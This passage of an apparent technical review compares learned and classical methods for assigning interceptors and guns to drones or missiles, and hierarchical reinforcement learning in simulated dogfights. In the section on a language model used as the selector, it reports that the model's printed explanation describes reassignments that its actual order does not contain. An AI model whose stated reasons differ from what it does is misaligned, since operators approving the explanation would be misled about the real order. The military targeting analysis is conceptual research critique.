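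Merkulov and colleagues found that the learned policy did better than the greedy search. This is better evidence for learning than Palmas's result, because both methods worked on a problem that already included motion. But greedy search can give poor answers when weapons differ in what they can reach, so the result does not show that learning would beat an exact solver.

Lee, Eom and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Weapon-Target Assignment to Support Military Decision-Making*, also measured ammunition, which Palmas did not. The comparison was again limited to simple rules. Lee and colleagues report that their policy improved achievement of the commander's objective by 27.17% and ammunition efficiency by 38.61%, while reducing ammunition cost by 11.98%. Shooting more often would not usually lower ammunition costs, so the improvement seems to come from better choices.

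*A transformer-based reinforcement learning approach for scalable weapon target assignment* (Yoon, Lee and Cho, 2025) does include exact algorithms. It presents a model called ARFA, short for "attention-based reinforcement learning framework for assignment". ARFA uses a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer calculates how strongly each item in its input should affect every other item, which suits a problem where the best target for one weapon depends on what the other weapons do.

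Yoon, Lee and Cho report that ARFA outperforms "selected exact and heuristic algorithms". An exact algorithm that runs to the end finds the best possible assignment for the problem it is given, so no learned model can find a better one. A model can still win by being faster, or by beating an exact algorithm that had to stop early. The result therefore depends heavily on which exact algorithm the researchers select, because the newer kind that Pytlak and colleagues ran can be thousands of times faster than the basic one.

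Pytlak and colleagues write that approximate reinforcement-learning methods may become viable for the dynamic problem as the techniques develop, but they chose repeated replanning instead.

### When training adds nothing

In a closely related task, a trained policy did no better than leaving the interceptors where they were. Babarytskyi (2026), in *Feasibility Ceilings Before Learning*, simulated 25 small interceptors that must spread out around the point where an incoming object will cross an imaginary plane in front of a defended site. The interceptors receive an imperfect prediction of that point and have four seconds to move. The defence succeeds if at least one interceptor is within three metres of the true crossing point.

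| Method | Success over 100 test cases |
|---|---|
| Interceptors stay where they are | 14% |
| PPO, first training run | 12% |
| PPO, second training run | 19% |
| PPO, third training run | 14% |
| Hexagonal pattern around the predicted point | 84% |

The hexagonal pattern comes from a geometric calculation and needs no training. Babarytskyi also calculated that no arrangement could succeed more than about 99% of the time, so the task was feasible and the policy had failed to learn it.

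The three training runs used the same algorithm and settings and differed only in their random seeds. A researcher with only the first run might have reported that PPO was worse than doing nothing, and one with only the second that it was a third better. All three runs together support neither conclusion, which is a reason to want more than one trained policy from Palmas.

Earlier versions of the task had been misleading in other ways. One had so few interceptors and such poor prediction that even perfect placement would have succeeded only about 10% of the time. Babarytskyi revised the reward five times before noticing this. In another, the interceptors started so close together that they succeeded 63% of the time without moving, so a trained policy with a similar score would have looked impressive.

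Babarytskyi therefore recommends publishing three numbers with every learned result: the best score the task allows, the score for doing nothing, and the score of a classical method. Palmas tested a policy that picks targets at random, which serves a similar purpose to doing nothing. However, Palmas gives no best possible score, and the hand-written rule is a poor substitute for a classical optimiser. A solver given the drones' true routes would roughly estimate how much damage is avoidable.

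The failure does not show that PPO is unsuitable for choosing targets. Babarytskyi trained each policy for 400,000 steps without searching for better settings, while Palmas searched for better settings and used 80 million steps. The placement policy also had to produce 50 continuous numbers at once, two for each interceptor, which is harder to learn than choosing from a list. Babarytskyi suggests that a network that treats interceptors as interchangeable, with a conventional algorithm to assign them to positions, would probably do much better.

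### A language model as the selector

A general-purpose language model can choose targets without training on simulated raids. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, tested this at the German Aerospace Center with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model far weaker than current ones. The model only pairs interceptors with targets. A standard guidance law then steers each interceptor so that the direction to its target stops changing, which puts the two on a collision course.

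At each decision, the simulation sends the model a written prompt listing the distance and closing speed between every interceptor and every target, the time until each target reaches the asset it threatens, each target's threat level, each asset's priority, and the previous assignment. Like Palmas's policy, the model receives a good deal of information about motion.

The prompt instructs the model to assign each interceptor to exactly one target. The model should prefer targets that are nearby, approaching fast and soon to arrive, give priority to important assets, and keep the previous assignment unless a change is clearly better. It outputs a row of numbers in which a 2 in the first position, for example, assigns interceptor 1 to target 2.

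An ordinary program checks the model's answer. It removes stray characters, confirms that the brackets and commas are in the right places, and changes any target number outside the valid range to the nearest valid one. That last step is questionable because it can create a proper-looking order that the model never produced. With ten targets, for example, a "12" would become a "10". If the answer is malformed, the program queries the model again. After repeated errors or a timeout, a conventional solver takes over.

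Autenrieb and Ostermann tested the system on one scenario, with ten interceptors, ten targets and three assets on a flat plane. The targets did not manoeuvre, the interceptors were already in the air, and the system had the position of every object. The interceptors stopped all ten targets within 290 seconds. Autenrieb and Ostermann say that three conventional methods achieved "similar or comparable" results, but give no figures for the comparison.

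The scenario was too easy for the result to show much, even though the model matched a conventional solver without special training. In the published algorithm, a conventional solver makes the first assignment, and the prompt then encourages the model to keep it. A program that copied the previous row of numbers would have kept the solver's assignment for the whole raid. Since the targets flew straight, it might well have stopped all ten too. Such a program would be a useful baseline, equivalent to Babarytskyi's stationary interceptors.

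The scenario also cannot show whether the model sets priorities well, because there are ten interceptors for ten targets and every target must get one. The conventional methods give each interceptor-target pair a score, which includes an amount for the target's threat level, and add up the scores. Each target appears in exactly one pair, so the threat amounts add up to the same total for every possible assignment and don't affect the solver's answer. Six interceptors against ten targets would be a much better test.

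Autenrieb and Ostermann see an advantage in not having to choose numerical weights for distance, speed and priority. Their prompt still includes preferences about all three, but in words, so the model determines how much distance matters compared with priority. An engineer cannot look up that trade-off or adjust it directly. With explicit weights, the engineer could at least see what a bad setting was.

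The paper also describes the model's decisions as interpretable, because the model can add a short explanation. The printed example gives some reason to doubt this. Its explanation describes reassigning interceptors 4 and 8, but the row of numbers is the same as in the previous assignment, so neither interceptor has a new target. The example may be only an illustration, but if real answers contained the same mismatch, an operator who relied on the explanation would be approving something different from the actual order.

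The model took one to two seconds to give each answer. That delay is acceptable in a raid lasting almost five minutes, and Autenrieb and Ostermann note that assignment systems typically update only once every one or two seconds. In Palmas's scenario, the fastest drones would fly 30 to 60 metres in that time, and 60 metres is almost half the distance to the nearest zone.

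## What target selection gains and loses by ignoring motion

A target selector can ignore motion, work from a summary of it, or plan every path itself. The choice affects how fast the selector can decide and which mistakes it can make. Published designs have roughly four degrees of separation between target selection and interception control.

| Degree of separation | What the selector receives about motion |
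|---|---|
| Motion ignored | Nothing: each kill probability stays the same wherever the weapon and target are |
| Motion summarised | One number for each weapon-target pair, such as the time to intercept |
| Effector state visible | Where each weapon points and whether it is ready to fire |
| Joint optimisation | The full equations of motion, which the same program uses to plan each path |

The assignment formula ignores motion if its kill probabilities are fixed, for instance at 0.8 for every weapon-target pair. *Fast Assignment in Asset-Guarding Engagements using Function Approximation* (Junnarkar, Sin and colleagues, 2024) summarises motion for the selector using only the shortest time in which each interceptor could reach each target. Palmas lets the policy observe the guns' angles and states. *Integrated Target Assignment and Trajectory Optimization for Many-to-Many Midcourse Guidance*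 (Jin, Shin and colleagues) chooses targets and plans paths in a single calculation.

A single time to intercept can be more useful than a larger amount of raw data, because its calculation already accounts for speed, distance and turning limits. Palmas's policy, by contrast, still has to learn the effect of turning speed in training.

### The joint problem and two assumptions that split it

Autenrieb and Ostermann start from the undivided problem. The task is to choose a target for each interceptor, and a steering command for every moment of its flight, so that the total cost of the engagement is as small as possible. In slightly simplified notation:

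$$\min_{x,\,a}\ \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\int_{t_0}^{t_f} c_{ij}\big(s_i(t),\,q_j(t),\,a_i(t),\,x_{ij}\big)\,dt$$

As in the assignment formula, $x_{ij}$ indicates whether interceptor $i$ is assigned to target $j$. The interceptor's position and velocity at time $t$ are $s_i(t)$, the target's are $q_j(t)$, and the steering command is $a_i(t)$. The cost at each moment, $c_{ij}$, can combine several aims, such as completing the mission and saving resources. The integral adds up this cost over the whole engagement. A solution must obey the equations of motion, stay within acceleration limits, and give each interceptor exactly one target.

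Choosing the best target for an interceptor requires knowing what paths it could fly, but planning a path requires a target. Autenrieb and Ostermann describe this combined problem as NP-hard and consider it too slow to solve directly in real time, even at moderate sizes. They make two assumptions to separate the two choices.

One assumption is that each pair's cost can be calculated as if no other pair existed, and that the total cost is the sum over the chosen pairs. This leaves out interactions between interceptors, such as crossing paths or approaching one target from two sides. The assumption is stricter than the assignment formula, which allows for two effectors firing at the same threat. In the earlier example with threats worth 10 and 6, one shot at the more valuable threat saves 8. If savings added up, two shots would save 16, more than the threat is worth.

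The other assumption is that each interceptor keeps its assigned target between updates. The selector chooses targets at set times, and a standard guidance law steers each interceptor in between.

After this split, the selector's only information about motion is what goes into the cost of each interceptor-target pair. Autenrieb and Ostermann describe a typical cost as a weighted sum of distance, relative speed, threat level and relevance to the mission. They warn that such sums can rank assignments wrongly when the real motion is complicated. For example, relative speed is the same whether two aircraft are flying towards each other or apart at 300 metres a second, so the selector cannot use it to distinguish a target that an interceptor is approaching from one it has already passed.

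### What separation saves

Ignoring motion removes most of the variables from target selection. With ten interceptors and ten targets, the selector makes 100 yes-or-no choices. If it also had to set three components of acceleration for each interceptor every tenth of a second for 30 seconds, it would have to choose another 9,000 numbers.

Junnarkar and colleagues measured how much computing time it takes to account for motion. Their method assigns interceptors to an equal number of targets so that the last interception happens as early as possible. With ten of each, a laptop took an average of 577 seconds to calculate the quickest path for all 100 possible pairs, then about a third of a millisecond to find the best assignment. A selector that ignored motion would save practically all of that time.

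But a selector can account for motion and still save computing time. Junnarkar and colleagues trained two neural networks in advance on solved examples, one to predict whether an interceptor can reach a target and the other to predict how long it will take. The networks fill in the table of 100 interception times in about four milliseconds. In random ten-against-ten engagements where interceptors could stop every moving target, the resulting assignment finished as early as the best possible one 96% of the time. In the other 4%, it still stopped all ten targets but finished slightly later.

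The networks were trained on targets that steer towards the defended asset in one particular way. When Junnarkar and colleagues made the targets steer more sharply than in training, the share of assignments that matched the best finishing time fell from 96% to 70%, and to 59% when the targets steered more sharply still. The mismatches delayed the last interception by only 1% to 2% on average in those cases. However, the targets never tried to dodge the interceptors, which would be a harder test. For engagements of this size, the need to assign targets quickly is now a weak reason to ignore motion entirely.

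Separation has helped with other unmanned aircraft too. *Task assignment algorithms for teams of UAVs in dynamic environments*, a thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes an architecture that first decides which points each aircraft will visit and then designs the paths. This greatly simplified the problem, but the assignment step alone was still too slow for real-time use, so the thesis uses a form of receding-horizon control to speed it up.

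A selector that ignores motion is also easier to test and reuse. Engineers can check its choices against a table of kill probabilities without building a flight model. The same selector would run unchanged with a slower gun, but it would give that gun the same orders unless someone first recalculated the kill probabilities.

### When one weapon cannot reach

Suppose effectors A and B again face threats worth 10 and 6, and the selector uses a kill probability of 0.8 for every effector-threat pair. This time, A is pointing away from the threat worth 10 and has almost no time to turn, so its true chance of stopping that threat is 0.1.

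| Assignment | Loss the selector expects | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A on first, B on second | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| B on first, A on second | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Both on first | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| Both on second | 10.24 | 10.24 |

The selector rates the top two plans as equal, so it may choose either. If it chose at random, the true loss would average 6.7, more than twice the selector's estimate. The worse of the two plans is barely better than firing both effectors at the less valuable threat and letting the other through. It is worse than leaving A idle and firing B at the more valuable threat, which would give a loss of 8.

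Correcting the selector's value for that pair from 0.8 to 0.1 would be enough for the ordinary formula to give the right plan, without any equations of motion.

Junnarkar and colleagues generated training data over a wide grid of starting positions and speeds for one interceptor and one moving target. Interception was possible in only 55% of the combinations. If each pair in a ten-against-ten engagement had that chance independently, an assignment made without considering motion would give every interceptor a reachable target only about once in 400 attempts. Real raids do not cover such a grid evenly, so the true rate could be much better or worse.

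### Time lost to turning

The guns in Palmas's simulator turn horizontally at up to 90 degrees a second, so a half-turn takes two seconds. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 60 metres in that time. The fastest drones can reach a protected zone four or five seconds after the raid begins, so a badly chosen half-turn can use up almost half the time available to stop them.

Turning can also reduce how often a gun fires, and a selector that ignores motion doesn't account for this. A gun needs half a second to recharge and can turn while it does so. If the next drone is within 45 degrees horizontally, the gun can usually be pointing at it by the time it has recharged, so the turn adds no delay. If every new target requires a half-turn, the gun can fire at most once every two seconds instead of up to twice a second.

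Distance is a poor substitute for this information, because the nearest gun may be the worst choice at the moment a drone passes close to it. When a drone flying at 30 metres a second passes less than about 19 metres horizontally from a gun, its direction from the gun briefly changes by more than 90 degrees a second, which is faster than the gun can turn. Palmas's guns stand 40 metres apart, so nearly every drone that flies straight across the row between them passes at least one gun that closely.

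### Repeated switching

If a selector ignores motion, its formula has no penalty for changing targets. Suppose two drones are almost equally dangerous and 90 degrees apart as seen from a gun. Small errors in their estimated positions could put one at the top of the list, then the other. Palmas's policy chooses a target every tenth of a second, and a gun can turn only nine degrees in that time. If the choice alternated at every step, the gun would swing back and forth through nine degrees and never fire at either drone.

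*Global Sensitivity Analysis for the Linear Assignment Problem* (2020) calls this "churning". It points out that if vehicles are taking the shortest paths to their destinations and the assignment was the best one at any point, changing it later can only add to the total distance. The paper calculates how far the costs can move before a different assignment becomes the best. If the measurement errors are smaller than that margin, the system can safely keep its current assignment. But if a target changes course, the original assignment may no longer be the best.

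A common remedy is to penalize each change. *Multi-Objective Cost Function for Mid-Course Target Assignment in Air-Defense Cooperative Guidance*, a German Aerospace Center study by Ostermann, Autenrieb and Schwarz, adds a fixed penalty to every pair that was not in the previous assignment. The right penalty is hard to choose. Suppose A and B start with the bad plan in the table above, and the selector then receives the correct kill probability. Swapping their targets would reduce the expected loss by 7 but create two new pairs, so any penalty above 3.5 per pair would keep A on a threat that it can hardly ever stop.

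Ostermann and colleagues prefer to discourage switching by favouring assignments that leave each interceptor with a high predicted speed at the end of its flight, since a missile loses speed when it turns. They found this more meaningful than a high fixed penalty for switching, and kept only a small penalty to stop the program from switching back and forth between nearly equal plans.

### Layers that pursue different objectives

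The assignment formula minimises expected loss, which depends on kill probability. Classical guidance laws minimise *miss distance*, how far the interceptor ends up from the target. Mudrik and Oshman (2026) argue in *Kill-Probability-Maximization Guidance* that these goals can conflict when the interceptor's estimate of the target's position is uncertain.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a warhead destroys everything within eight metres and nothing beyond. One way of steering would miss by one metre half the time and by 11 metres the other half, an average of six metres. Another would always miss by seven metres. A control layer that minimised the average miss distance would choose the first and destroy the target half the time, although the second would destroy it every time.

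Mudrik and Oshman simulated an interceptor against a target that dodges at the most difficult moment for the interceptor. In the case with the largest gain, a standard guidance law destroyed the target in 53% of runs. A version that allowed for uncertainty but still minimised miss distance reached 65%, and one that maximised kill probability instead reached 89%. About two-thirds of the improvement came from changing the objective. With another guidance law and a small warhead, however, both revised versions did worse than the original.

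These results also show why a selector should not treat kill probability as a fixed property of a weapon. With the same standard guidance law and warhead, the interceptor destroyed 81% of targets that dodged at random times but only 53% of those that dodged at the moment hardest for the interceptor. If the selector in the two-threat example assumed a kill probability of 0.8 and the true probability was 0.53 for every pair, sending one effector to each threat would leave an expected loss of 7.5 instead of the predicted 3.2. An engineer who changes the guidance law also needs to update the selector's kill probabilities, even if the interface stays the same.

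### Results when selectors account for motion

Merkulov and colleagues (2024) simulated 24 interceptors against 20 targets. Twenty interceptors each go straight for one target, and the other four follow as reserves in case some of the first shots miss. The reserves are already in flight, so the selector sends each one towards an intermediate point from which it could still reach several targets. For every candidate point, the selector receives a list of the targets within reach. A shot has an 80% chance of success if the target is reachable and no chance otherwise.

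| Candidate points for each reserve | Surviving targets, greedy rule | Surviving targets, trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.08 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.93 | 1.90 |
| 7 | 1.89 | 1.86 |
| 9 | 1.87 | 1.84 |

Without reserves, an average of four targets would survive. Merkulov and colleagues calculated that this average would fall to about 1.2 if the reserves could reach any target. With nine candidate points, the trained policy achieved about 78% of that reduction.

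Training contributed little of this. With nine candidate points to send the reserves to, the trained policy let through about 1.5% fewer targets than the greedy rule. Increasing the number of candidate points from three to nine reduced the number of targets let through by about 10% under either method, about seven times the effect of training. Training also failed to converge when there were six or more reserves.

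The reward was also mismatched with the goal of stopping targets, because it measured how much each choice improved the reserves' coverage of the targets rather than how many they stopped. After 15 million training steps, the policy already earned more reward than the greedy rule but let about as many targets through. Merkulov and colleagues continued training to 200 million steps.

A planner who ignored motion would have expected 1.2 survivors in this scenario, but at least 1.8 got through. The interceptors' physical limits caused that gap, and even a perfect selector could not close it entirely. To measure how much ignoring those limits worsens the result, Merkulov and colleagues would have needed to test a selector that sent reserves without checking what they could reach.

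In one example engagement with 13 interceptors and ten targets, all ten first shots finished within about 19 seconds. The reserve interceptors had little time to change course between results, so the first choice of intermediate point mattered most. Replanning after every shot is less useful when the interceptors cannot move far enough to carry out the new plan.

*Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cooperative Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment in a Multiagent Engagement* (Merkulov, Iceland and colleagues, 2025) relates the chance of interception to the time and manoeuvring required, rather than treating a target as either reachable or not. The trained policy again performed only slightly better than the greedy rule.

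Ostermann and colleagues predict motion in more detail. Before each decision, their program simulates every interceptor's flight to every target, using the interceptor's flight model and guidance law. It records the predicted time and final speed, and takes into account how close to a protected asset the interception might happen. The interceptors repeat this calculation once a second and whenever a target or interceptor appears or disappears.

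In one example with three interceptors and three targets, a target began an eight-second turn. Four seconds into the turn, the program swapped the targets of two interceptors, and three seconds later it made another swap, so the middle interceptor had three different targets in three seconds. The program assumes that each target will continue in its current direction, so its predictions during a turn are out of date almost immediately. All three targets were still intercepted.

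In another example, three interceptors faced four targets, one of which had a tenth of the value of the others. The program never assigned an interceptor to that target. Each full scenario took around ten seconds to simulate on an ordinary laptop. Ostermann and colleagues give no baseline, such as keeping the original assignment throughout, and no averages over many raids. The program reacts sensibly to changes in these examples, but they don't establish whether it stops more targets than a simpler selector would.

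Jin and colleagues remove the separation. Their program improves a set of paths in repeated steps and solves a small assignment problem at each step, so targets and paths change together under one objective. They report that the computing time is acceptable, whereas Ostermann and colleagues do not yet expect interceptors to solve the joint problem during flight. The joint method also finds only a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve, although a very different one might be better. An exact solver for the separated problem avoids that weakness, but the values it is given for each pairing of interceptor and target may describe the motion badly.

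### When ignoring motion is harmless

Ignoring motion doesn't harm the decision if the same assignment would still be best with motion included. An error that is the same for every pair often doesn't change the choice. If all the kill probabilities in the two-threat example were really 0.5 instead of 0.8, the selector would greatly underestimate the loss, but sending one effector to each threat would still be the best plan. Sending both at the more valuable threat would be better only if the probabilities were below 0.4.

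Differences between pairs are more dangerous. They tend to be small when every weapon can reach every target with time to spare, for example when similar launchers are close together and the targets are distant and flying steadily. Autenrieb and Ostermann's test was fairly easy in this respect, which may be why all the methods they tried performed about equally well. Differences are also small for one of Palmas's guns if its next targets are all within the angle it can turn while recharging.

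The losses from ignoring motion are likely to be large when drones arrive from several directions at close range, or when some weapons turn much more slowly than others. Designers can check this by simulating many raids, calculating the best assignment with and without motion, and counting how often the two differ. They should also measure the extra loss each time the assignments differ, because Junnarkar and colleagues' networks often missed the best finishing time by only a per cent or two.

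## Training the two layers together or one after the other

In most of the designs described so far, only the target selector learned, and a guidance law or a gun with a fixed turning speed carried out the interception. Some researchers train both layers. The control layer's abilities then change as it learns, so a designer has to decide whether to train the layers together or one after the other. The best-documented examples simulate fighter aircraft at close range instead of ground-based defences, but they divide the work similarly. A high-level policy, often called the commander, decides what each aircraft should do, and low-level policies fly it.

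### How a high-level choice starts a low-level policy

Researchers usually describe this arrangement with the *options framework*, which Sutton, Precup and Singh set out in 1999. An option is a low-level policy, which picks every action while the option runs, together with rules for starting and stopping it. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) defines these rules as an initiation set, which contains the situations in which the high level may choose the option, and a termination condition, which gives the probability that the option stops in each situation.

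A gun might have the option "engage drone 7", which can start only if drone 7 is flying and within range. The low-level policy then turns the gun and fires. The option stops when the drone is down or out of range, or after two seconds, and the high level chooses again.

Options last for different lengths of time, so the high level has to value a whole stretch of activity. In the textbook form, the value of choosing option $o$ in situation $s$ is

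$$Q(s,o)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r_1+\gamma r_2+\dots+\gamma^{\tau-1}r_\tau+\gamma^{\tau}\max_{o'}Q(s',o')\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is the number of steps the option lasts, $r_1$ to $r_\tau$ are the rewards collected during those steps, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $s'$ is the situation when the option stops. The last term is the value of making the best choice next, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all possible random outcomes.

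The high level can choose a target ("take the aircraft on the left"), a behaviour ("retreat") or both. If it chooses only a behaviour, something else has to pick the target, often a crude rule such as "the nearest".

In *Distributed hierarchical reinforcement learning in multi-agent adversarial environments* (2022), Naderializadeh, Soleyman and colleagues describe a system whose high level only assigns targets, as Palmas's selector does for guns. Each aircraft carries its own high-level policy and a low-level policy that acts only on the selected target. They trained the high level by reinforcement learning and the low level by neuroevolution, which makes random changes to many networks and keeps the ones that perform best. In their simulations, this design did better than non-hierarchical methods.

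Two earlier papers from Selmonaj's group combine both kinds of choice. In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023), the commander tells each aircraft either to escape or to fight one of its three nearest opponents. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, May 2025) measures how much choosing targets helps, by comparing commanders that could pick a target with commanders that could only order "fight" or "escape". Under the second kind, each fighting aircraft went for its nearest opponent. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulated three-against-three fights that the commander's team won.

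| Opponents the commander can see | Chooses behaviour only | Chooses behaviour and target |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest two | 53.5% | 63.7% |
| All three | 43.3% | 48.2% |

Selmonaj and colleagues made the same comparison in eight variants of the system. Choosing the target raised the win rate in all eight, by 5 to 13 percentage points, but never cut the loss rate by more than 2.3 points. It mostly led to wins instead of draws, in which both teams still had aircraft when time ran out.

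The commander also did better when it could see fewer opponents. Selmonaj and colleagues suggest that the task became simpler, which is plausible because a third opponent adds more input and another choice. But each figure seems to come from a single trained commander, so chance in training could account for some of the difference, as it did between Babarytskyi's runs. The advantage of choosing a target is more convincing because it appeared in all eight comparisons.

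### Why training both at once is unstable

In the formula above, the option's duration, its rewards and the situation it leads to all depend on the low-level policy. If that policy is still being trained, the correct value of every high-level choice keeps changing.

Suppose the score is +5 for winning a fight, −5 for losing one and 0 for retreating. Early in training, the low-level attack policy flies badly and wins only 30% of its fights. Ordering an attack is worth 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 5 = −2 on average, so the high level learns to retreat. With practice, the attack policy might have reached 70%, which would make an attack worth +2, but it gets little practice because the high level has stopped ordering attacks.

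The low level has a similar problem, because the situations it faces depend on a high level that is also changing. When an aircraft is lost, the reward does not show whether the order or the flying was at fault. Old experience can also mislead, because a recorded loss after an attack order may reflect a low-level policy that has since changed.

The two levels can still be trained together. HIRO, a hierarchical method from 2018, does this and rewrites the stored high-level orders to better match what the current low level would do. Other methods alternate, training one level for a while and then the other. In air combat, however, researchers have mostly trained the low level first and then *frozen* it, meaning its network no longer changes.

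Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, trained the low level first and then the high level for Lockheed Martin's entry in a simulated dogfighting contest. They froze the low level to avoid training the high level while the policies beneath it kept changing, and ruled out alternating between the two levels because the task was too complex. Freezing also let them reuse a low-level policy in several versions of the system.

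A frozen low level is effectively part of the commander's environment. The commander can learn when each skill works but cannot improve a skill or add one, so the pair can never do better than the best possible sequence of the existing skills.

### A commander with three frozen policies

In the October 2025 paper, Selmonaj and colleagues used JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator with realistic aerodynamics, to train policies for two aircraft, the F-16 and the slower A-4. Each aircraft type has three low-level policies, which learn from different rewards:

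- "Engage" earns reward for getting behind the enemy and pointing at it.
- "Attack" earns reward for destroying the enemy, and more for doing so from behind.
- "Defend" earns reward for increasing the distance to the enemy.

These policies learned in one-against-one fights, with opponents that became harder in four stages. The opponent first flew towards random points, then pursued the learner, then used a copy of the learner's policy, and finally used policies picked at random from the third stage. The last stage helped, as the F-16's final attack policy beat its predecessor in 64% of fights and lost in 15%, and the A-4's won 56% and lost 19%.

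Selmonaj and colleagues then froze all six policies and trained a commander for each aircraft type in three-against-three fights. The commander picks attack, engage or defend for each aircraft, and the chosen policy deals with the nearest enemy. Each choice lasts at most 15 low-level steps, and ends sooner if an aircraft is shot down or leaves the map. If a low-level step is the same as the simulator's time step, a hundredth of a second, the commander chooses again at least every 0.15 seconds, which is too fast for a human commander to review the orders.

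The table shows results over 1,000 fights for each team size. Simple policy optimization (SPO) is a recent alternative to PPO, the algorithm that Palmas used. The "single policy" has no commander and controls the aircraft directly.

| Fight | Commander trained with SPO: win / draw / loss | Commander trained with PPO: win / draw / loss | Single policy: win / draw / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | 90% / 3% / 7% | 88% / 3% / 9% | 0% / 2% / 98% |
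| 5 against 5 | 87% / 4% / 9% | 82% / 6% / 12% | 0% / 5% / 95% |
| 10 against 10 | 83% / 6% / 11% | 80% / 7% / 13% | 0% / 6% / 94% |

The comparison in the last column favored the two-layer system, because the single policy skipped the four training stages and had to learn to fly while fighting opponents that already flew well. Selmonaj and colleagues did not test removing one component at a time, so the zeros could come from the missing layer, the missing stages or both. The May 2025 paper has the same weakness, since its non-hierarchical policy also trained without stages. A fair comparison would give a single policy the same stages and the same total amount of training.

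The opposing teams provide better evidence because they flew with the same frozen policies but picked among them at random, with a 70% chance of attack, 20% of engage and 10% of defend. In three-against-three fights, the SPO commander used nearly the same mixture (76%, 20% and 4%) and still won 90% of the time. Since neither team could fly better than the other, the advantage seems to come from using each behaviour at the right moment. However, there is no baseline team that always attacks. Such a team might do quite well, since attack already made up three-quarters of the commander's choices.

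The commanders also coped with more aircraft than they had trained with. However, Selmonaj and colleagues let these fights run ten times longer than in training, because most large ones would otherwise have ended in draws. In their 2023 paper, the commander's advantage disappeared in larger fights, which they attributed partly to its seeing only three opponents. The October 2025 commander sees only two and wins 83% of ten-against-ten fights. The 2023 commander's limited view was therefore probably not its main problem, although too much else changed between the papers to be sure.

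If the low-level policies are trained against one opponent and then frozen, the commander cannot give them all the information they need. The commander sees the two nearest enemies, but each low-level policy sees only one, and no order can pass on information about the other. If a second enemy approaches from behind, the commander can order "defend", but the aircraft will then move away from the nearest enemy, possibly straight towards the other.

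### One commander for every aircraft, or one for each type

The three papers differ on whether the commander needs information about what it is commanding. In the 2023 and May 2025 papers, a single commander directed two quite different aircraft.

| | First type | Second type |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 900 knots | 600 knots |
| Fastest turn | 5° per second | 3.5° per second |
| Cannon range | 2 km | 4.5 km |
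| Rockets | Yes | No |

The commander receives an aircraft's position, speed and heading but not its type or ammunition. It could infer the type only indirectly, for example from a speed above 600 knots. An enemy three kilometres straight ahead is within cannon range of the second type but not the first, yet the commander's inputs could be identical in both cases. In the May 2025 version, the commander earns a small bonus for ordering an attack on an enemy within five kilometres and nearly straight ahead, whichever aircraft it is directing.

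Selmonaj and colleagues defend the shared commander by arguing that each type's low-level policies have learned to handle any combat situation. In terms of the four degrees of separation, the commander receives each aircraft's position and heading but no summary of what it can do, so the frozen policies have to compensate for that missing information.

The October 2025 paper uses a separate commander for each aircraft type, although both types have identical cannons and differ only in how they fly. Its system won 90% of its three-against-three fights, compared with 63.7% for the best shared commander in the May paper. The gap doesn't show that separate commanders are better, because the May simulator kept every aircraft at one height and modelled only speed and direction, while the October one modelled full three-dimensional flight. The opponents, rewards, training algorithm, available orders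 and length of the fights also changed.

A controlled test would compare a shared commander with separate commanders trained in the same simulator. A test requiring less work would be to have the F-16's commander direct A-4s and count the extra losses. The existing runs could also help. Selmonaj and colleagues report how often the commanders chose each behaviour only as an average over both aircraft. If the F-16's and A-4's commanders made nearly the same choices in the same situations, one commander would probably have been enough.

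### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The best-known contest between a layered and an unlayered system took place in August 2020. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, had paid eight teams to build programs that could fly a simulated F-16 in a one-on-one dogfight. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that the teams first faced programs written by the organisers, then each other, and that the top four went on to a knockout round.

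Lockheed Martin's hierarchical agent came second. Its high level, the "policy selector", chose among three frozen policies ten times a second. One tried to stay behind the opponent, where the opponent was least able to respond. The other two took shots from any direction, one aggressively and one cautiously. There was only one opponent, so the selector chose behaviours, not targets. Each low-level policy could fight a whole battle alone, so the selector's contribution can be measured. Pope and colleagues found that the selector did at least as well against every opponent as the best single policy. In 100 fights against each, the version they entered beat the cautious shooter 62–26 and the aggressive one 65–16, although its own options included versions of both.

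The winner was Falco, from Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people. Host's *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win* reports that the company's vice president, Brett Darcey, credited the victory to using reinforcement learning for everything from controlling the aircraft to tactical decisions. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Darcey said that Heron used PPO and a simple reward based mainly on the distance to the target and how directly the aircraft pointed at it. Falco accumulated 31 years of simulated flight. It trained in a league of 102 agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*.

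Heron trained control before tactics. Darcey said the company wanted expert handling first, to avoid agents that "knew what to do but couldn't execute it". This order resembles Lockheed's, but Heron had no separate frozen layer, so Falco's flying could keep improving as its tactics changed.

Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, told Aviation Week that many of the fights with Lockheed were decided by aim. Both aircraft were pointing at each other and doing damage, but Falco kept its opponent inside the one-degree firing cone for longer. Bell attributed this to smoother control, since Falco made about ten adjustments a second while many competitors seemed to make 50. Pope and colleagues confirm the figure of 50 for their own low-level policies. If Bell is right, Lockheed lost because of its control layer. Its selector could not have fixed the problem, because it could only switch to another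 frozen policy.

The result is weak evidence against layers in general, because the two agents also differed in training algorithm, reward and number of training opponents. Darcey told Overt Defense that Heron might not have won if the final had taken place in June or July. Both agents beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0, but they had perfect information about the opponent's position, which no real aircraft has.

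### Faults that come with a frozen layer

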